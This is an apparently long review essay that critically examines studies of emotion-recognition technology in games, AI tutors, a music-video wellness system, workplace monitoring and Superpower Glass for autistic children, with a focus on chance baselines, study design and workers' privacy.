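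The F1 score is less impressive than it sounds, because trailers are meant to be interesting and most participants were interested most of the time. The average counts that Fairclough and colleagues report imply that participants rated about 71% of trailers as interesting. A program that ignored the sensors and always answered "high interest" would therefore have agreed with them 71% of the time and had an F1 of about 0.83. The real program agreed with them about 81% of the time, which is only about 10 percentage points better.

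Fairclough and colleagues suggest several ways in which users' judgement could go wrong:

- **Expectation.** New technology with impressive sensors can produce a halo effect, in which people assume that the system works well before they have seen much of it. Perceived accuracy was high for the first version and fell by 9 points for the second.
- **Trust.** As people see more results, including mistakes, they form a more realistic view of what the system can do, and this affects how far they trust it. Someone who has come to trust a system may then give it the benefit of the doubt, especially when unsure of their own feelings.
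- **Entrainment.** The program said "high interest" so often that participants may have drifted toward that answer without noticing. Some may also have treated the session as a game in which the aim was to match the program.

Entrainment is a particular problem here because the program was trained on the participants' answers. If they drifted toward "high interest", the next version would give that answer more often, which would push them further. Agreement would rise even if the program were no better at detecting their interest. Agreement did rise in the last version, but more training data or tiredness could also explain this.

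The evidence for a halo effect is weaker. Participants answered before they heard the program's result, so being impressed by the equipment couldn't have changed their opinion of that result. F1 also fell in the second version, so perhaps the program just got worse. Fairclough and colleagues didn't ask people to estimate the program's accuracy, which would have been a better test. They admit that the experimenter's presence was another weakness, since some people don't like to disagree with a person in the room.

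*The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) provides better evidence for expectation effects. It describes experiments in which researchers falsely told players that a game adapted to their performance, and these players found the game more immersive. In the preset-accuracy experiments, everyone was told a similar story, so the story can't explain why high accuracy did better than low accuracy. But it may have led players to judge the system more favorably at every accuracy level.

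A system's output can also change how people feel, or at least how they say they feel. *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) studied smartwatch users whose readings contradicted their own sense of how they were doing. People who were certain of their feelings trusted themselves, but a reading that suggested they were worse off sometimes worried them. Some felt better after seeing a more positive reading, and a few felt that it dismissed their negative emotions. The sample was small, but if a reading can shift someone's mood, asking them afterwards whether the reading was right is a poor way to check its accuracy.

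### MathBuddy: an emotion module on and off

MathBuddy (Kar, Böss and colleagues, 2025) is a mathematics tutor built on a large language model. It gets information about a student's emotions from the text of their messages and from a webcam. Software classifies these emotions as positive, neutral or negative. The tutor then receives an instruction to challenge a student who seems positive and to motivate one who seems negative. The paper is inconsistent about neutral students, whom the tutor should motivate according to one passage but challenge according to the prompt.

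Thirty people aged 15 to 55, most of them members of the university that built the tutor, tried it. Each solved one geometry problem and one probability problem, in sessions of up to 10 minutes. The software detected emotions in both sessions, but the tutor used them in only one. Kar and colleagues randomised the order of the problems and of the two conditions, and participants knew that there were two versions but not which came first. This is a good design because each person serves as their own comparison, and the webcam ran both times, so being watched can't explain a difference between the versions.

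Afterwards, participants read the transcript of their emotion-aware session and corrected any label they thought was wrong. The system's labels matched the corrected ones 60% of the time.

| Participant's corrected label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 57% | 98% |
| Neutral | 71% | 15% |
| Positive | 79% | 41% |

The system caught 98% of negative states mainly because it labelled so many messages negative. Together, the figures imply that it gave this label to more than four-fifths of messages, when participants judged about half to be negative. A program that labelled every message negative would have had 100% recall for negative states and roughly 50% accuracy, so the system's 60% accuracy is a modest gain.

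Part of the cause is a rule that any positive or negative signal overrides a neutral one. The camera also seems to contribute. The text software detected no boredom, its only negative category, in the 460 messages from the two conditions, so the negative labels apparently came from faces. Some students may just have been frowning in concentration.

Even 60% may be too high. Participants saw the system's label first and changed it only if they disagreed, which makes it easy to let a doubtful label stand. They were also recalling how they had felt some minutes earlier, in a session where the tutor had already acted on the labels. A better test would have hidden the labels and asked participants to supply their own.

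Participants' average ratings were generally higher with the emotion module on, across 15 questions on things like whether the tutor adapted to their needs. But Kar and colleagues report no significance test for these ratings, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance. They did test facial expressions. Positive expressions lasted 1.14 seconds on average with the module on and 0.93 seconds with it off (p = 0.046). This difference of about a fifth of a second was measured by the same kind of face software whose labels participants had to correct. It would also not be significant after a standard correction for running three tests, and the other two, for neutral and negative expressions, found no significant difference. The emotional tone of the students' messages did not differ significantly either.

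For a tutor, the most important outcome is learning. Participants took a six-question test once before both sessions and once after both, but the paper doesn't report the scores, so the study gives no evidence about learning. Twenty minutes of tutoring might not have changed the scores much anyway. Because participants took no test between the sessions, only the questions on each session's topic could show which version taught them more.

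Kar and colleagues also report a 23-point gain, but it comes from an automatic evaluation with no students. A scoring model rated the tutor's replies above reference replies 82% of the time when the tutor's language model had emotion information, and 59% of the time without it. With a longer and more detailed prompt, the rate was 46% in both cases. A smaller language model did worse when it received only the emotion label, and better when the prompt also said how a teacher should respond to it. A label is of no use unless the tutor can respond suitably to it, so some of the gain could come from the teaching advice rather than the recognition.

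### EmoHeal: a correlation of 0.72

EmoHeal tries to improve people's mood directly (Wan, Liang and Zhang, 2025). Users write about how they feel, and a language model scores the text for 27 emotions. The system turns these scores into musical qualities, such as tempo and brightness, and picks a three-minute video of nature scenes with matching music. The video is meant to start from users' current mood and lead them toward a calmer one, an approach music therapists call the iso-principle.

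Forty people, mainly students at the university where the system was built, wrote about their mood, watched one video and filled in a questionnaire. On a five-point agreement scale, their average rating was 4.12 for "Watching the video had a positive impact on my mood" and 4.05 for "The generated video accurately reflected the emotions I described in my text". The two ratings correlated at 0.72. Wan and colleagues say that this "statistically validates our entire fine-grained approach", and that more accurate recognition goes with a greater therapeutic benefit.

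The correlation fits this explanation. If the system understood what you wrote, it could choose a video that suited you, and you would feel better. But the correlation could easily have other causes. Someone who enjoyed the video might agree with every pleasant statement about it. Some people agree with most statements on any questionnaire, and others rarely choose the top of a scale. People who already believed in music therapy might have been more likely both to feel better and to think the system understood them.

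A little arithmetic shows how far this can go. Suppose that recognition has no effect on mood at all, and that each answer is the sum of two independent parts, the person's general liking for the experience and some random variation specific to that question. The correlation between the answers is then the share of variance that comes from general liking:

r = variance of liking / (variance of liking + variance of the random part)

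If liking accounts for 72% of the variance in each answer, the correlation between them is 0.72. EmoHeal's data can't rule this out, because the same people gave both answers on the same scale, in the same questionnaire, after the same video.

The study also didn't measure how accurately the system recognised its participants' emotions, since nobody compared the emotions it detected with the ones they felt. The question about accuracy was about the video, and a soothing lake might "reflect" a sad message and an anxious one equally well. Participants described their mood in words before the video but didn't rate it, so there was no earlier score to compare with, and no group watched something else. The researchers tested the mood rating against 3, the neutral point of the scale. The result shows that people said the video helped, but not that it helped more than three minutes of any pleasant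 music would have. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on self-report, a single session and a narrow group of people.

Measuring real accuracy and correlating it with mood would be an improvement, but it wouldn't show whether better recognition causes the benefit, because people who can describe their feelings clearly may be both easier to classify and easier to cheer up. To test that, researchers have to vary recognition accuracy and keep everything else the same.

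### Sham labels

One way to test whether recognition helps is to give some people the wrong labels. In a sham-label version of EmoHeal, every participant would write about their mood and hear the same explanation of the system. Half would get a video chosen from their own text, and half would get one chosen from somebody else's. If both groups' moods improved equally, the improvement would be due to the video or the belief that a machine had understood them. If the first group improved more, recognition would explain some of the improvement. Participants would rate their mood before and after the video, and say how accurate they thought the system was.

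Shuffling real labels between participants is better than drawing them at random from the full list, because random draws would assign rare emotions too often and might look absurd. Shuffling keeps the overall mix of videos the same and changes only who gets which video.

MathBuddy would need more than two versions, because its emotion module does several things. The table sets out what each comparison would show.

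| Comparison | What a difference in learning or ratings would show |
|---|---|
| Module on, against module off | The module as a whole has an effect, including its extra encouragement |
| Shuffled labels, against module off | Encouragement helps even when it ignores the student's mood |
| The system's own labels, against shuffled labels | Recognising this student's mood adds something |
| Labels supplied by the student, against the system's own labels | Better recognition would help further |

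Kar and colleagues ran only the comparison in the top row. Their system labels so many messages negative that a shuffled label would match the original about 70% of the time, so a test of the system's labels against shuffled ones could easily find no difference. This makes the students' own labels especially useful. If a tutor given those labels teaches no better than one given shuffled labels, there is little reason to build a better recogniser for it. Researchers could also use the method of the preset games, asking students how they feel after each message and giving the tutor the correct answer 60%, 80% or 100% of the time.

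The newest affective game still lacks this kind of comparison. *Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dance game that adjusts to the player's emotions and to how well they copy the moves. Its emotion recognition was 81% accurate across seven states. In a trial with 20 people, those who used it reported a lower mental load and more positive feelings than those who played at a fixed difficulty, and they copied the moves more accurately (82.5% against 74.8%). These results are better than those of most earlier games. But the game responded to performance as well as emotion, so it differed from the fixed version in two ways. It also adjusts the speed of the dance, and almost anyone will copy a slower dance more accurately, whatever the reason for slowing it down. A third group, whose game responded only to performance, would have shown whether the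 emotion recognition added anything.

Perhaps researchers avoid comparing real labels with sham ones because such studies need many participants. The difference between real and sham labels is likely to be smaller than the difference between a system and nothing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two separate groups, a study needs about 175 people in each. Letting everyone try both versions reduces the number, but people may then notice which one uses the real labels. Measuring the effect of weeks of use needs a longer randomised trial.

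Sham labels also involve deception, and a video chosen for another person's mood could upset someone in real distress. Geršak and colleagues told their players the truth afterwards, which seems enough for a game of Snake. A study of a wellness product would be safer if it recruited people who are not in distress, as EmoHeal did, and let them stop at any time.

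## Emotion recognition at work: what the software saw and what workers reported

The games and tutors detect a person's emotions to help that person. At work, the software detects employees' emotions, but the employer often gets the results. Employees may therefore have reason to worry even when the software identifies their feelings correctly.

### A day of faces and diaries

Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, compared the output of face-analysis software with diaries office workers kept on the same day. The 15 participants, nine women and six men, worked at a large technology company, mostly as researchers, developers and interns. Each took part on one day that had no more than two meetings.

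A webcam on top of the monitor pointed at the participant's face. The software continuously estimated probabilities for anger, contempt, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and assigned the remaining probability to "neutral". It stored these scores but no video. It also logged mouse and keyboard activity, open windows and the person's distance from the screen. It collected 104 hours of data, about seven hours per person, which the researchers averaged over five-minute intervals. The emotion detector was about 87% accurate, but its developers measured this against crowdworkers' labels.

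Participants wrote a diary entry every 30 minutes, and whenever they started a new task, saying what they were doing and how they felt. Each participant wrote between 16 and 40 entries, for a total of 331. The next day, a researcher showed them charts of the software's output with their diary entries written on top, and interviewed them for about 45 minutes.

### How the researchers counted a match

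The diaries contained phrases such as "enthusiastic" and "not good", which don't correspond to the software's seven emotions. Kaur and colleagues therefore reduced both to positive, neutral or negative valence. They counted the software's happiness and surprise as positive and its other five emotions as negative. Two researchers coded the diary entries and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77).

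They then compared each diary entry with the software's output from the five minutes before it. If someone wrote at 9:30 that they felt good, the researchers counted a match if the output from 9:25 to 9:30 was also positive. Only 215 entries had usable data from both sources, partly because people sometimes worked away from their desks.

Such output is usually summarised by the dominant emotion, the one with the highest average score in the interval. For 11 of the 15 people, this was "neutral" all day, because people show little facial expression when using a computer. When Kaur and colleagues excluded neutral to look for subtler signals, the remaining emotions were mostly negative. The dominant emotion matched the diaries 35.4% of the time. The software's most common mistake was classifying a positive entry as neutral or negative.

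The interviews help explain this. One participant was short, sat far from the screen and looked up at it, which the software classified as anger. Another glanced sideways whenever somebody walked past the office, and suspected this was why the software reported contempt. When a third yawned, the software reported surprise. Since surprise counted as positive, a tired person could get a positive score.

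Kaur and colleagues don't say what agreement to expect by chance, but we can estimate it. They report that the diary entries were spread fairly evenly over the three valences. Suppose that exactly a third were in each, and that a program assigned valences without looking at anyone, in proportions *a*, *b* and *c*. Its expected match rate would be:

⅓*a* + ⅓*b* + ⅓*c* = ⅓(*a* + *b* + *c*) = ⅓

Chance agreement is therefore about 33%, or about 72 matches out of 215, whichever label the software favours. The software got 76 matches. Random variation alone would often produce a difference that large, so the researchers could learn almost nothing from the dominant emotion about what people wrote in their diaries.

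### From 35.4% to 58.6%

Kaur and colleagues tried to improve the match with two new measures. An emotion spike occurs when an emotion's score rises above the person's average for the day and reaches at least 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. A baseline emotion is one that the software detects at some level for 90% of the day. Removing baseline emotions prevents the software from counting someone as sad all day because it detects a little sadness in their resting face.

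These changes raised the match rate by less than one percentage point, to 36.3%. The improvement came only when the researchers added information about what people were doing. They called someone "active" if their mouse and keyboard use was above their own daily average and they were leaning toward the screen. Participants had said that being absorbed in a task felt good, but the software usually labeled it negative, so the researchers changed negative and neutral labels to positive whenever someone was active.

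| Measure | Matches out of 215 | Match rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, if the diary entries were evenly spread | about 72 | about 33% |
| Dominant emotion | 76 | 35.4% |
| Emotion spikes, without baseline emotions | 78 | 36.3% |
| Dominant emotion, adjusted for activity | 65 | 30.2% |
| Emotion spikes, without baseline emotions, adjusted for activity | 126 | 58.6% |

The best result is well above chance, but almost all of the gain came from the mouse, the keyboard and the person's distance from the screen. Kaur and colleagues don't report how well activity data alone would have performed, so we don't know how much the face contributed. The rule also introduces new errors. One participant felt good about a programming task at 3pm and found it "slow and tiring" by 3:45. If she was still typing hard, the rule would have labelled her positive both times. After the adjustment, the software wrongly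 classed 28 neutral entries as positive, up from 11.

The 58.6% is also probably too high, because the researchers chose the interval length, the 0.20 threshold and the activity rule using data and interviews from the same 15 people they tested the result on. A fair test would apply the finished rule to new workers.

Kaur and colleagues also report that a chi-squared test found no significant difference between their best version and the diaries (p = 0.39). However, the statistics they give fit a test of the overall shares of positive, neutral and negative labels. The match rate is more useful, because two sources can have the same shares and still disagree about most individual entries. For example, randomly shuffling the diary labels would leave the shares identical, but only about a third of the entries would match.

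### Why participants thought it was 85% accurate

In the interviews, participants judged that the software had described 183 of the 215 moments (85%) accurately, a rate far higher than its measured accuracy. They were judging the activity data as well as the emotion labels, and one was amazed that the activity charts alone revealed the day's to-do list. Most had also expected very little, and Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that pleasant surprise may have made participants generous. People can also easily find reasons why a chart fits a day they already remember.

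Some of the disagreement arose because the diaries were incomplete. One participant's data showed several spikes of surprise, and the participant then remembered finding a paper that changed everything about their project, which they had forgotten to write down. Another had spikes of happiness after a very good meeting that the diary didn't mention. Kaur and colleagues conclude that reported affect isn't the ground truth, and that neither signal should replace the other. That is reasonable, but the researchers knew the surprise and happiness were real only because the participants confirmed it.

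### What 15 people can and can't show

The study is good evidence against the claim that software that scores well on a benchmark will correctly identify how people feel in an office. A single office where it doesn't is enough to refute that as a general rule. The study also fits Barrett and colleagues' argument that a facial movement doesn't reveal its cause.

The study doesn't give an error rate for offices in general. The participants did similar jobs in one building, and people on a sales floor or in a hospital might show different expressions. The 215 comparisons also aren't independent, because the software will repeatedly misread someone whose resting face looks angry. It ran only on desktop computers, so the study missed many of the meetings and conversations in which people are more expressive. The study is several years old, and newer software detects facial movements better.

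The findings about men and women are especially uncertain. The software assigned sadness as a baseline emotion to all nine women but not to most of the six men. Kaur and colleagues say that their results, after removing baseline emotions, fit earlier research in which women smile more. But the software might tend to read women's resting faces as sad, and the sample is too small to separate the two explanations. An employer using the raw scores might conclude that its female staff were unhappy.

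Most participants said they would like such a tool for tracking their own moods. But they didn't want to share the data with any organisation, and one wouldn't install it without being sure that nobody else could see the results. A more accurate tool wouldn't remove this objection, because it was about who would get the data.

### What data subjects expect

Studies of other data subjects have found similar worries. For *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) surveyed 395 US adults. A sample balanced to match the population by age, sex and race provided 289 of them, and the other 106 came from an extra sample of people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people who had experienced mental illness. Participants first rated their comfort with 28 scenarios in which an employer detected emotions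 for an apparently useful purpose, such as diagnosing mental illness earlier. They then described in their own words any benefits and risks they saw for themselves.

About 32% saw no benefit at all. The table gives the share of participants who mentioned some of the main benefits and harms.

| Possible benefit | Share | Possible harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More awareness and support from employers | 30.6% | Loss of privacy | 50.9% |
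| Earlier detection of health problems | 15.9% | Wrong inferences that employers believe | 36.0% |
| Better management of work and performance | 15.4% | Unfair decisions about firing, benefits or promotion | 33.4% |
| A safer workplace | 10.9% | More power for employers | 19.7% |
| Less biased decisions | 3.0% | Bias and discrimination | 15.9% |

These figures count people who thought of a point and wrote it down, so they don't show how many would agree if asked. For example, 7.6% said they would change how they behaved to suit the system, but others might do so too. The scenarios had suggested several benefits and no harms, which makes the number of harms people mentioned more striking. However, nearly everyone was imagining a system they hadn't knowingly used. Real surveillance may be less frightening than they imagined, or more tiring over time.

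Corvite and colleagues also report that 71.7% of those who saw no benefit belonged to a marginalised group. This doesn't show that marginalised people were more sceptical than others, because the researchers had deliberately increased their share of the sample. We would have to compare the 71.7% with that share to find out.

*Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) analysed 86 patent applications rather than workers' opinions. It found that many of the proposed systems would take or prompt actions that affect people's employment. This suggests that inventors have considered the kinds of uses that make workers worry about their jobs, though a patent application doesn't mean that anyone will build the product.

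The largest of these surveys, *My Boss the Computer* (Mantello, Ho and colleagues, 2021), is also the hardest to interpret. Its respondents were 1,015 students from 48 countries, all at one international university in Japan. The paper reports that 52% had a negative view of "AI managers". Men, business students, students from richer households and those who called themselves familiar with AI tended to be more positive.

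None of the three attitude questions mentioned emotion, though Mantello and colleagues present the result as a finding about emotional AI and later researchers have cited it that way. The questions asked whether managers should use "AI/smart algorithms" to measure performance or screen applicants, and whether students worried about their autonomy at work. A student could be happy for software to sort CVs and still object to a camera that looks for boredom. The regional comparisons are also weak outside Asia. The finding that 75% of Europeans and North Americans were worried or neutral comes from only 37 people. The survey is better evidence that attitudes to automated management vary than that any one region accepts emotion recognition.

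### Emotional privacy and emotional labour

For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) looked for people who had worked under emotion-recognition software and interviewed 15 US workers for about 90 minutes each. Six knew that their employer used software to infer their emotions or other inner states. Three worked in customer service, and the others were a teacher, a healthcare aide and a research associate. The other nine workers imagined that the monitoring already in their workplace could also detect emotions.

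The findings are organised around two ideas. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild coined the term emotional labour for the work of producing or suppressing feelings because a job demands it, such as staying cheerful with a rude customer. Roemmich and colleagues add emotional privacy, or privacy over one's own emotions.

Emotional labour can protect emotional privacy. An employee who smiles through a bad meeting does what the job requires and also hides what they think from the manager. Emotion recognition makes this harder in two ways. First, it enforces the smile. One customer service worker described a prompt to smile more that appeared during calls if she didn't sound "perky enough". She had to stay upbeat even with customers who insulted her for being a Black woman. Second, the software is supposed to detect the feeling behind the smile. The teacher said she had to control her face and voice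 during remote lessons so that the software wouldn't reveal that she disliked a lesson plan. She felt that she wasn't even allowed to have negative feelings.

In the interviews, the healthcare aide also described a case of serious harm, in which monitoring picked up a pregnant colleague's low mood. The software may well have been right that she felt bad. She hadn't told their employer that she was pregnant, but felt forced to do so to explain herself. The employer later told her to improve or quit, and she eventually left.

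A sample of fifteen people is too small to show how common such cases are, and this one is second-hand. The researchers also relied on workers' reports that their employers used emotion recognition, so some systems may have done less than the workers thought. This matters less than it seems, because someone who believes that a camera is reading their mood will control their face whether or not it is.

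### Why a more accurate system can be worse

Corvite and colleagues and Roemmich and colleagues both argue that more accurate emotion recognition could make some harms worse, although developers usually treat mistakes as the main problem. Workers keep some privacy when a system is often wrong, because they can fool it or plausibly say that it made a mistake, and they lose that privacy if it is nearly always right. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), who reviewed 53 studies of technology for emotional support in *From Regulation to Support*, likewise note that developers who focus on accuracy often overlook users who find precise inferences uncomfortable.

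Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 employees are unhappy and thinking of leaving, and that a manager denies promotion to anyone the software flags as unhappy. Software that flags 10 people at random would, on average, flag one unhappy employee and nine contented ones. Perfect software would flag all 10 unhappy employees and nobody else.

| | Chance that an unhappy employee loses out | Chance that a contented employee loses out | People who lose out |
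|---|---|---|---|
| Useless software | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Perfect software | 100% | 0% | 10 |

Perfectly accurate software protects contented employees, but just as many people are punished. Unhappy employees are ten times as likely to be punished for feelings they never chose to share. They may have good reasons for those feelings, such as a bereavement or a manager who punishes unhappiness.

However, the example also shows how bad software can harm workers. The useless version gets nine contented people punished for nothing. Its mistakes protect the unhappy ones only if the manager knows that the software is unreliable. If the manager believes it, nobody can successfully dispute a flag, and errors that fall mainly on one group become discrimination. One of the women Roemmich and colleagues interviewed, a factory supervisor, said that people often misread her face as upset, and that the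 software's mistakes about her were probably her biggest fear. Better accuracy would help her.

Greater accuracy makes a system worse for a worker when the worker wants to keep the feeling private, the software gives it to somebody with power over them, and that person may use it against them. If any of these conditions is missing, accuracy may help. A diary app that only its owner can read should be as accurate as possible. The same goes for a system that reliably gets overworked people more help, as nearly a third of Corvite and colleagues' participants hoped. But a buyer can't tell from an accuracy score whether an employer will respond to the results with help or a warning.

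### Consent, team averages and safety

Defenders of emotion recognition at work can reply that employers should use it only with consent, only for groups or only for safety. Each limit would remove some harm, but works less well when the employer can fire the worker.

Consent works when people can refuse without penalty. Kaur and colleagues' participants could decline the study, and the software sent no video to anyone. Among the monitored workers Roemmich and colleagues studied, only one had an employer who asked for consent. Staff at his call centre had to sign to keep their jobs, and one colleague who didn't sign had to leave. In Corvite and colleagues' survey, 3.5% said they would refuse such a system, for example by quitting, but many people can't afford to quit.

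Employees can feel pressure to sign a consent form even when there is no official penalty for refusing. If 95 of 100 employees agree, the manager may wonder what the other five have to hide, which gives those five a reason to sign too. For consent to mean much, the system would have to be off by default, with no way for managers to find out who had turned it on. A private mood tracker can meet these conditions, but a system whose purpose is to tell managers how each person feels can't.

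The second reply is to show managers only team averages. Roemmich and colleagues report that Microsoft's Viva, a workplace analytics product, shows individual data only to the employee and gives managers combined figures with random noise added. This is much better than sending managers a score for each person, but averages can reveal individuals if a team is small. Suppose the average stress score of a six-person team is 50. One person goes on holiday, the others' scores stay the same, and the average falls to 44. The six scores added up to 300 and the remaining five add up to 220, so the absent person's score was 80.

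Adding noise makes this calculation unreliable, but a small team's average needs so much noise that it becomes nearly useless. Averaging also doesn't correct systematic mistakes. If software classifies concentration as anger, a team that concentrates hard will look angry however many people are in it. Employees may also still feel that they have to perform, because a sensor is still pointed at them. A manager who wants to know how a team is doing can use an anonymous survey instead. One interviewee, a social worker, said she didn't mind her employer asking how she felt, because she could choose what to answer.

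Safety is the most convincing argument for emotion recognition at work, at least for some uses. The factory supervisor, who worked around dangerous machinery, thought that detecting fatigue could prevent accidents. Fatigue is fairly directly linked to accidents, and the right response, a break, needn't harm the worker. Detecting anger to prevent violence is much harder to defend. The supervisor pointed out that she could be furious enough to want to shoot someone without intending to do it. Suppose that one employee in 10,000 is dangerous, and that software correctly flags that person but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every correct one, and a false alarm about violence could get someone fired or bring in the police.

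Safety systems also have to be used only for safety, because an employer who installs fatigue detection to prevent accidents could later use the records to find slow workers. One manager told Roemmich and colleagues that emotion data could help to "build a case" against someone the company wanted to fire. A safer design would warn the worker or stop the machine, keep no record and send nothing to the people who decide on pay and promotion. But workers usually can't check whether an employer follows this design. Tech Brew, a technology news site, reports that emotional surveillance is spreading to more white-collar jobs, and that the United States has no federal equivalent of the European Union's ban on most emotion recognition at work.

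## Emotion-reading glasses for autistic children

Superpower Glass, a system built at Stanford University, read other people's faces for the autistic child wearing it, mostly those of the child's family. Autism is a developmental condition that affects how people communicate and interact, and the developers believed that autistic children needed help recognising expressions. They wanted to provide that help at home because American families can wait up to 18 months for behavioural therapy.

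### How the glasses worked

The system ran on Google Glass, a frame worn like glasses, with an outward-facing camera, a small display at the edge of the wearer's view and a speaker that sends sound through the skull. Wall explains in *Upgraded Google Glass Helps Autistic Kids "See" Emotions* that Glass got too hot when it analysed faces itself. The developers therefore had it send video to a phone, which found the face, classified the expression and sent back the result, typically within a tenth of a second.

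A green box lit up when the software detected a face. Then an emoji appeared, a voice named the expression, or both happened. The possible expressions were happy, sad, angry, scared, surprised, disgusted, "meh" (a child-friendly word for contempt) and neutral. Wall imagines a boy called Jimmy who is tidying the cutlery while his mother rushes to make dinner. She shouts, he looks up, and the glasses show him an angry face, but he still has to work out why she is angry.

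A classifier that works for 98% of people doesn't help a child whose parents are in the other 2%. The developers therefore recorded each relative's resting face and classified later expressions by how they differed from it, so that a grandfather with a furrowed brow wouldn't always be classified as angry. Kaur and colleagues also corrected for resting faces, but this did little to make their results match office workers' diaries. The glasses had an easier task because they only had to identify the expression, not the feeling behind it.

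Families used the glasses in 20-minute sessions with a choice of three activities. In Capture the Smile, the child tried to provoke a particular expression, for example by telling a joke. In Guess the Emotion, a parent acted out an emotion and marked the child's guess on the phone. In free play, the family went about ordinary life with the cues switched on. Afterwards, parent and child could watch the video together, with a timeline coloured by emotion. The system also collected data on relatives, and families could delete any recording.

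### Trying the glasses at home

The developers first tested the glasses in a laboratory with 20 children, according to *Superpower Glass* (2020), and then sent them home with families. *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool* (Daniels, Schwartz and colleagues, 2018) reports on 14 of these families. Parents filled in the Social Responsiveness Scale (SRS-2), a 65-item questionnaire on which higher scores mean greater social difficulty. The average score fell from 80.1 to 72.9. Eleven of the children also played the Emotion Guessing Game, in which a researcher acts out 40 expressions and the child names them. Their average rose from 28.5 correct answers to 38.

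These gains are large, but the study had no control group. Of the 24 families who enrolled, five withdrew before using the glasses at home, and the researchers excluded another five for using them too little. The results therefore describe the families who got on best with the device. The parents and the researcher who ran the guessing game knew what the glasses were for. The game used the same 40 expressions in the same order every time.

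In the interviews, ten of the 14 children said they had noticed the software making mistakes, and six parents said they had made their expressions more emotive because of its accuracy. Some children were therefore practising on exaggerated expressions, which a parent such as Jimmy's mother is unlikely to make when she is really angry.

### The randomised trial

In 2019, Catalin Voss and colleagues published a randomised trial in *JAMA Pediatrics* of 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12, 63 of them boys. All were already receiving applied behaviour analysis, a therapy that teaches skills in small steps and rewards progress. Forty were assigned to use the glasses as well, while the other 31 continued with therapy alone. For six weeks, the children assigned the glasses were supposed to use them in three sessions a week with relatives and one with their therapist.

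The trial had four main outcomes. Because testing four outcomes makes a false positive more likely than testing one, the researchers counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.0125.

| Outcome | Source of the score | Result, compared with therapy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Vineland socialisation scale | Parents' answers about everyday behaviour | 4.58 points better (p = 0.005) |
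| SRS-2 | Parents' questionnaire | No significant difference |
| NEPSY-II affect recognition | The child, tested with photographs of faces | No significant difference |
| Emotion Guessing Game | The child, naming acted expressions | No significant difference |

The Vineland scale has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so the difference between the groups was about 0.3 standard deviations. Given the margin of error, it could be anywhere from roughly 1.4 to 7.8 points. The statistical model estimates that scores fell by 1.56 points over time without the glasses. This suggests that the treated children gained about 3 points and that the rest of the difference came from a decline in the comparison group.

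Six weeks after treatment ended, the treated children's Vineland gain had shrunk and was no longer significant. Their scores on the SRS-2 and the guessing game were significantly better than at the start, but by then there was no comparison group, so practice could explain the improvement.

Many families also dropped out. Furfaro (2019), in *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say*, reports that 35 of the 71 children were lost by the end of follow-up, 19 of them before treatment finished. Those 19 were 13 of the 40 treated children and 6 of the 31 controls, according to *Occhiali ad alta tecnologia per il miglioramento della socializzazione nei bambini* (Bertoldi, Brutti and colleagues, 2020), an appraisal by an Italian paediatric reading group. Most left because they had difficulty using the device. Treated families used the glasses on only about 12 of the 24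 days requested.

Voss and colleagues included every randomised child in their main analysis, which is good practice but can't recover missing scores. In effect, their model assumes that the children who left would have changed much like similar children who stayed. Among those who stayed, the difference was 5.38 points. If the 13 treated children who left got no benefit, the average effect across all 40 would be 5.38 × 27/40, or about 3.6 points. With the margin of error from the main analysis, the p-value would be about 0.025, which is above the trial's threshold.

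The researcher who recorded the scores didn't know which group a child was in, but the parents who supplied the Vineland answers did. Rebecca Jones, a neuroscientist interviewed by Furfaro, said that seeing a child wear the glasses may have changed how parents saw the child's behaviour. That can't fully explain the Vineland result, because the SRS-2 also relies on parents and didn't improve significantly. A measure that depended less on parents would still have helped. The trial's registry entry, copied in trials.co's *Examining the Efficacy of a Mobile Therapy for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, lists one, a 12-minute play session in which researchers observe the child's social communication. The published paper doesn't include it among its secondary outcomes. The entry first appeared in June 2018, two months after the trial ended, so it can't show which outcomes the researchers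 had chosen in advance.

### Classifier accuracy and the parents' scale

Voss and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy, or how often the cue matched the expression on a relative's face, at 72%. The Vineland scale measures how well the child gets on with people in daily life, most of which happens without the glasses, so either score could be high while the other is low.

The green box might help even if every emoji were wrong, because it rewards the child for looking at a face. Guess the Emotion didn't use the classifier, yet families chose it in about 40% of sessions. The glasses may also have given families a reason to play together, and 13 of the 14 parents in the home study said the glasses had increased quality family time. But even a perfect classifier might help little if the children's difficulty isn't recognising expressions. The psychologist Connie Kasari told Furfaro that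 most autistic children can recognise emotions, but don't understand how to interpret them in context or "know what to do about it".

The trial's results fit this doubt. Parents reported better socialisation, but the children didn't become significantly better at naming expressions. This isn't proof, because Voss and colleagues say the trial may have been half the size it needed to be. Wall says "we don't really know why" the system works. To find out, Stanford started a study that gave some children a version focused on looking at faces and others one focused on recognising emotions. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Investigation of Mechanisms of Action in Superpower Glass* lists 20 participants and the status "terminated", without a reason.

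Shuffling the labels would distinguish between these explanations, as it could for a tutor, but it would teach children the wrong names for their parents' expressions. It would be better to give one group the full glasses and another group glasses that show only the green box. If both groups improved equally, the emotion recognition would be unnecessary.

### What happened next, and newer evidence

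Stanford licensed the system to Cognoa, a company founded by Dennis Wall, who led the project. In February 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the system "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but isn't approval. In June 2021 the FDA authorised a different Cognoa product, an aid for diagnosing autism, according to HIT Consultant, a health technology news site. Google stopped selling the Glass hardware in March 2023 and ended support that September, according to its *Glass Enterprise Edition Announcement FAQ* (2023). Daniels and colleagues had written their software so that it could be moved to other smart glasses.

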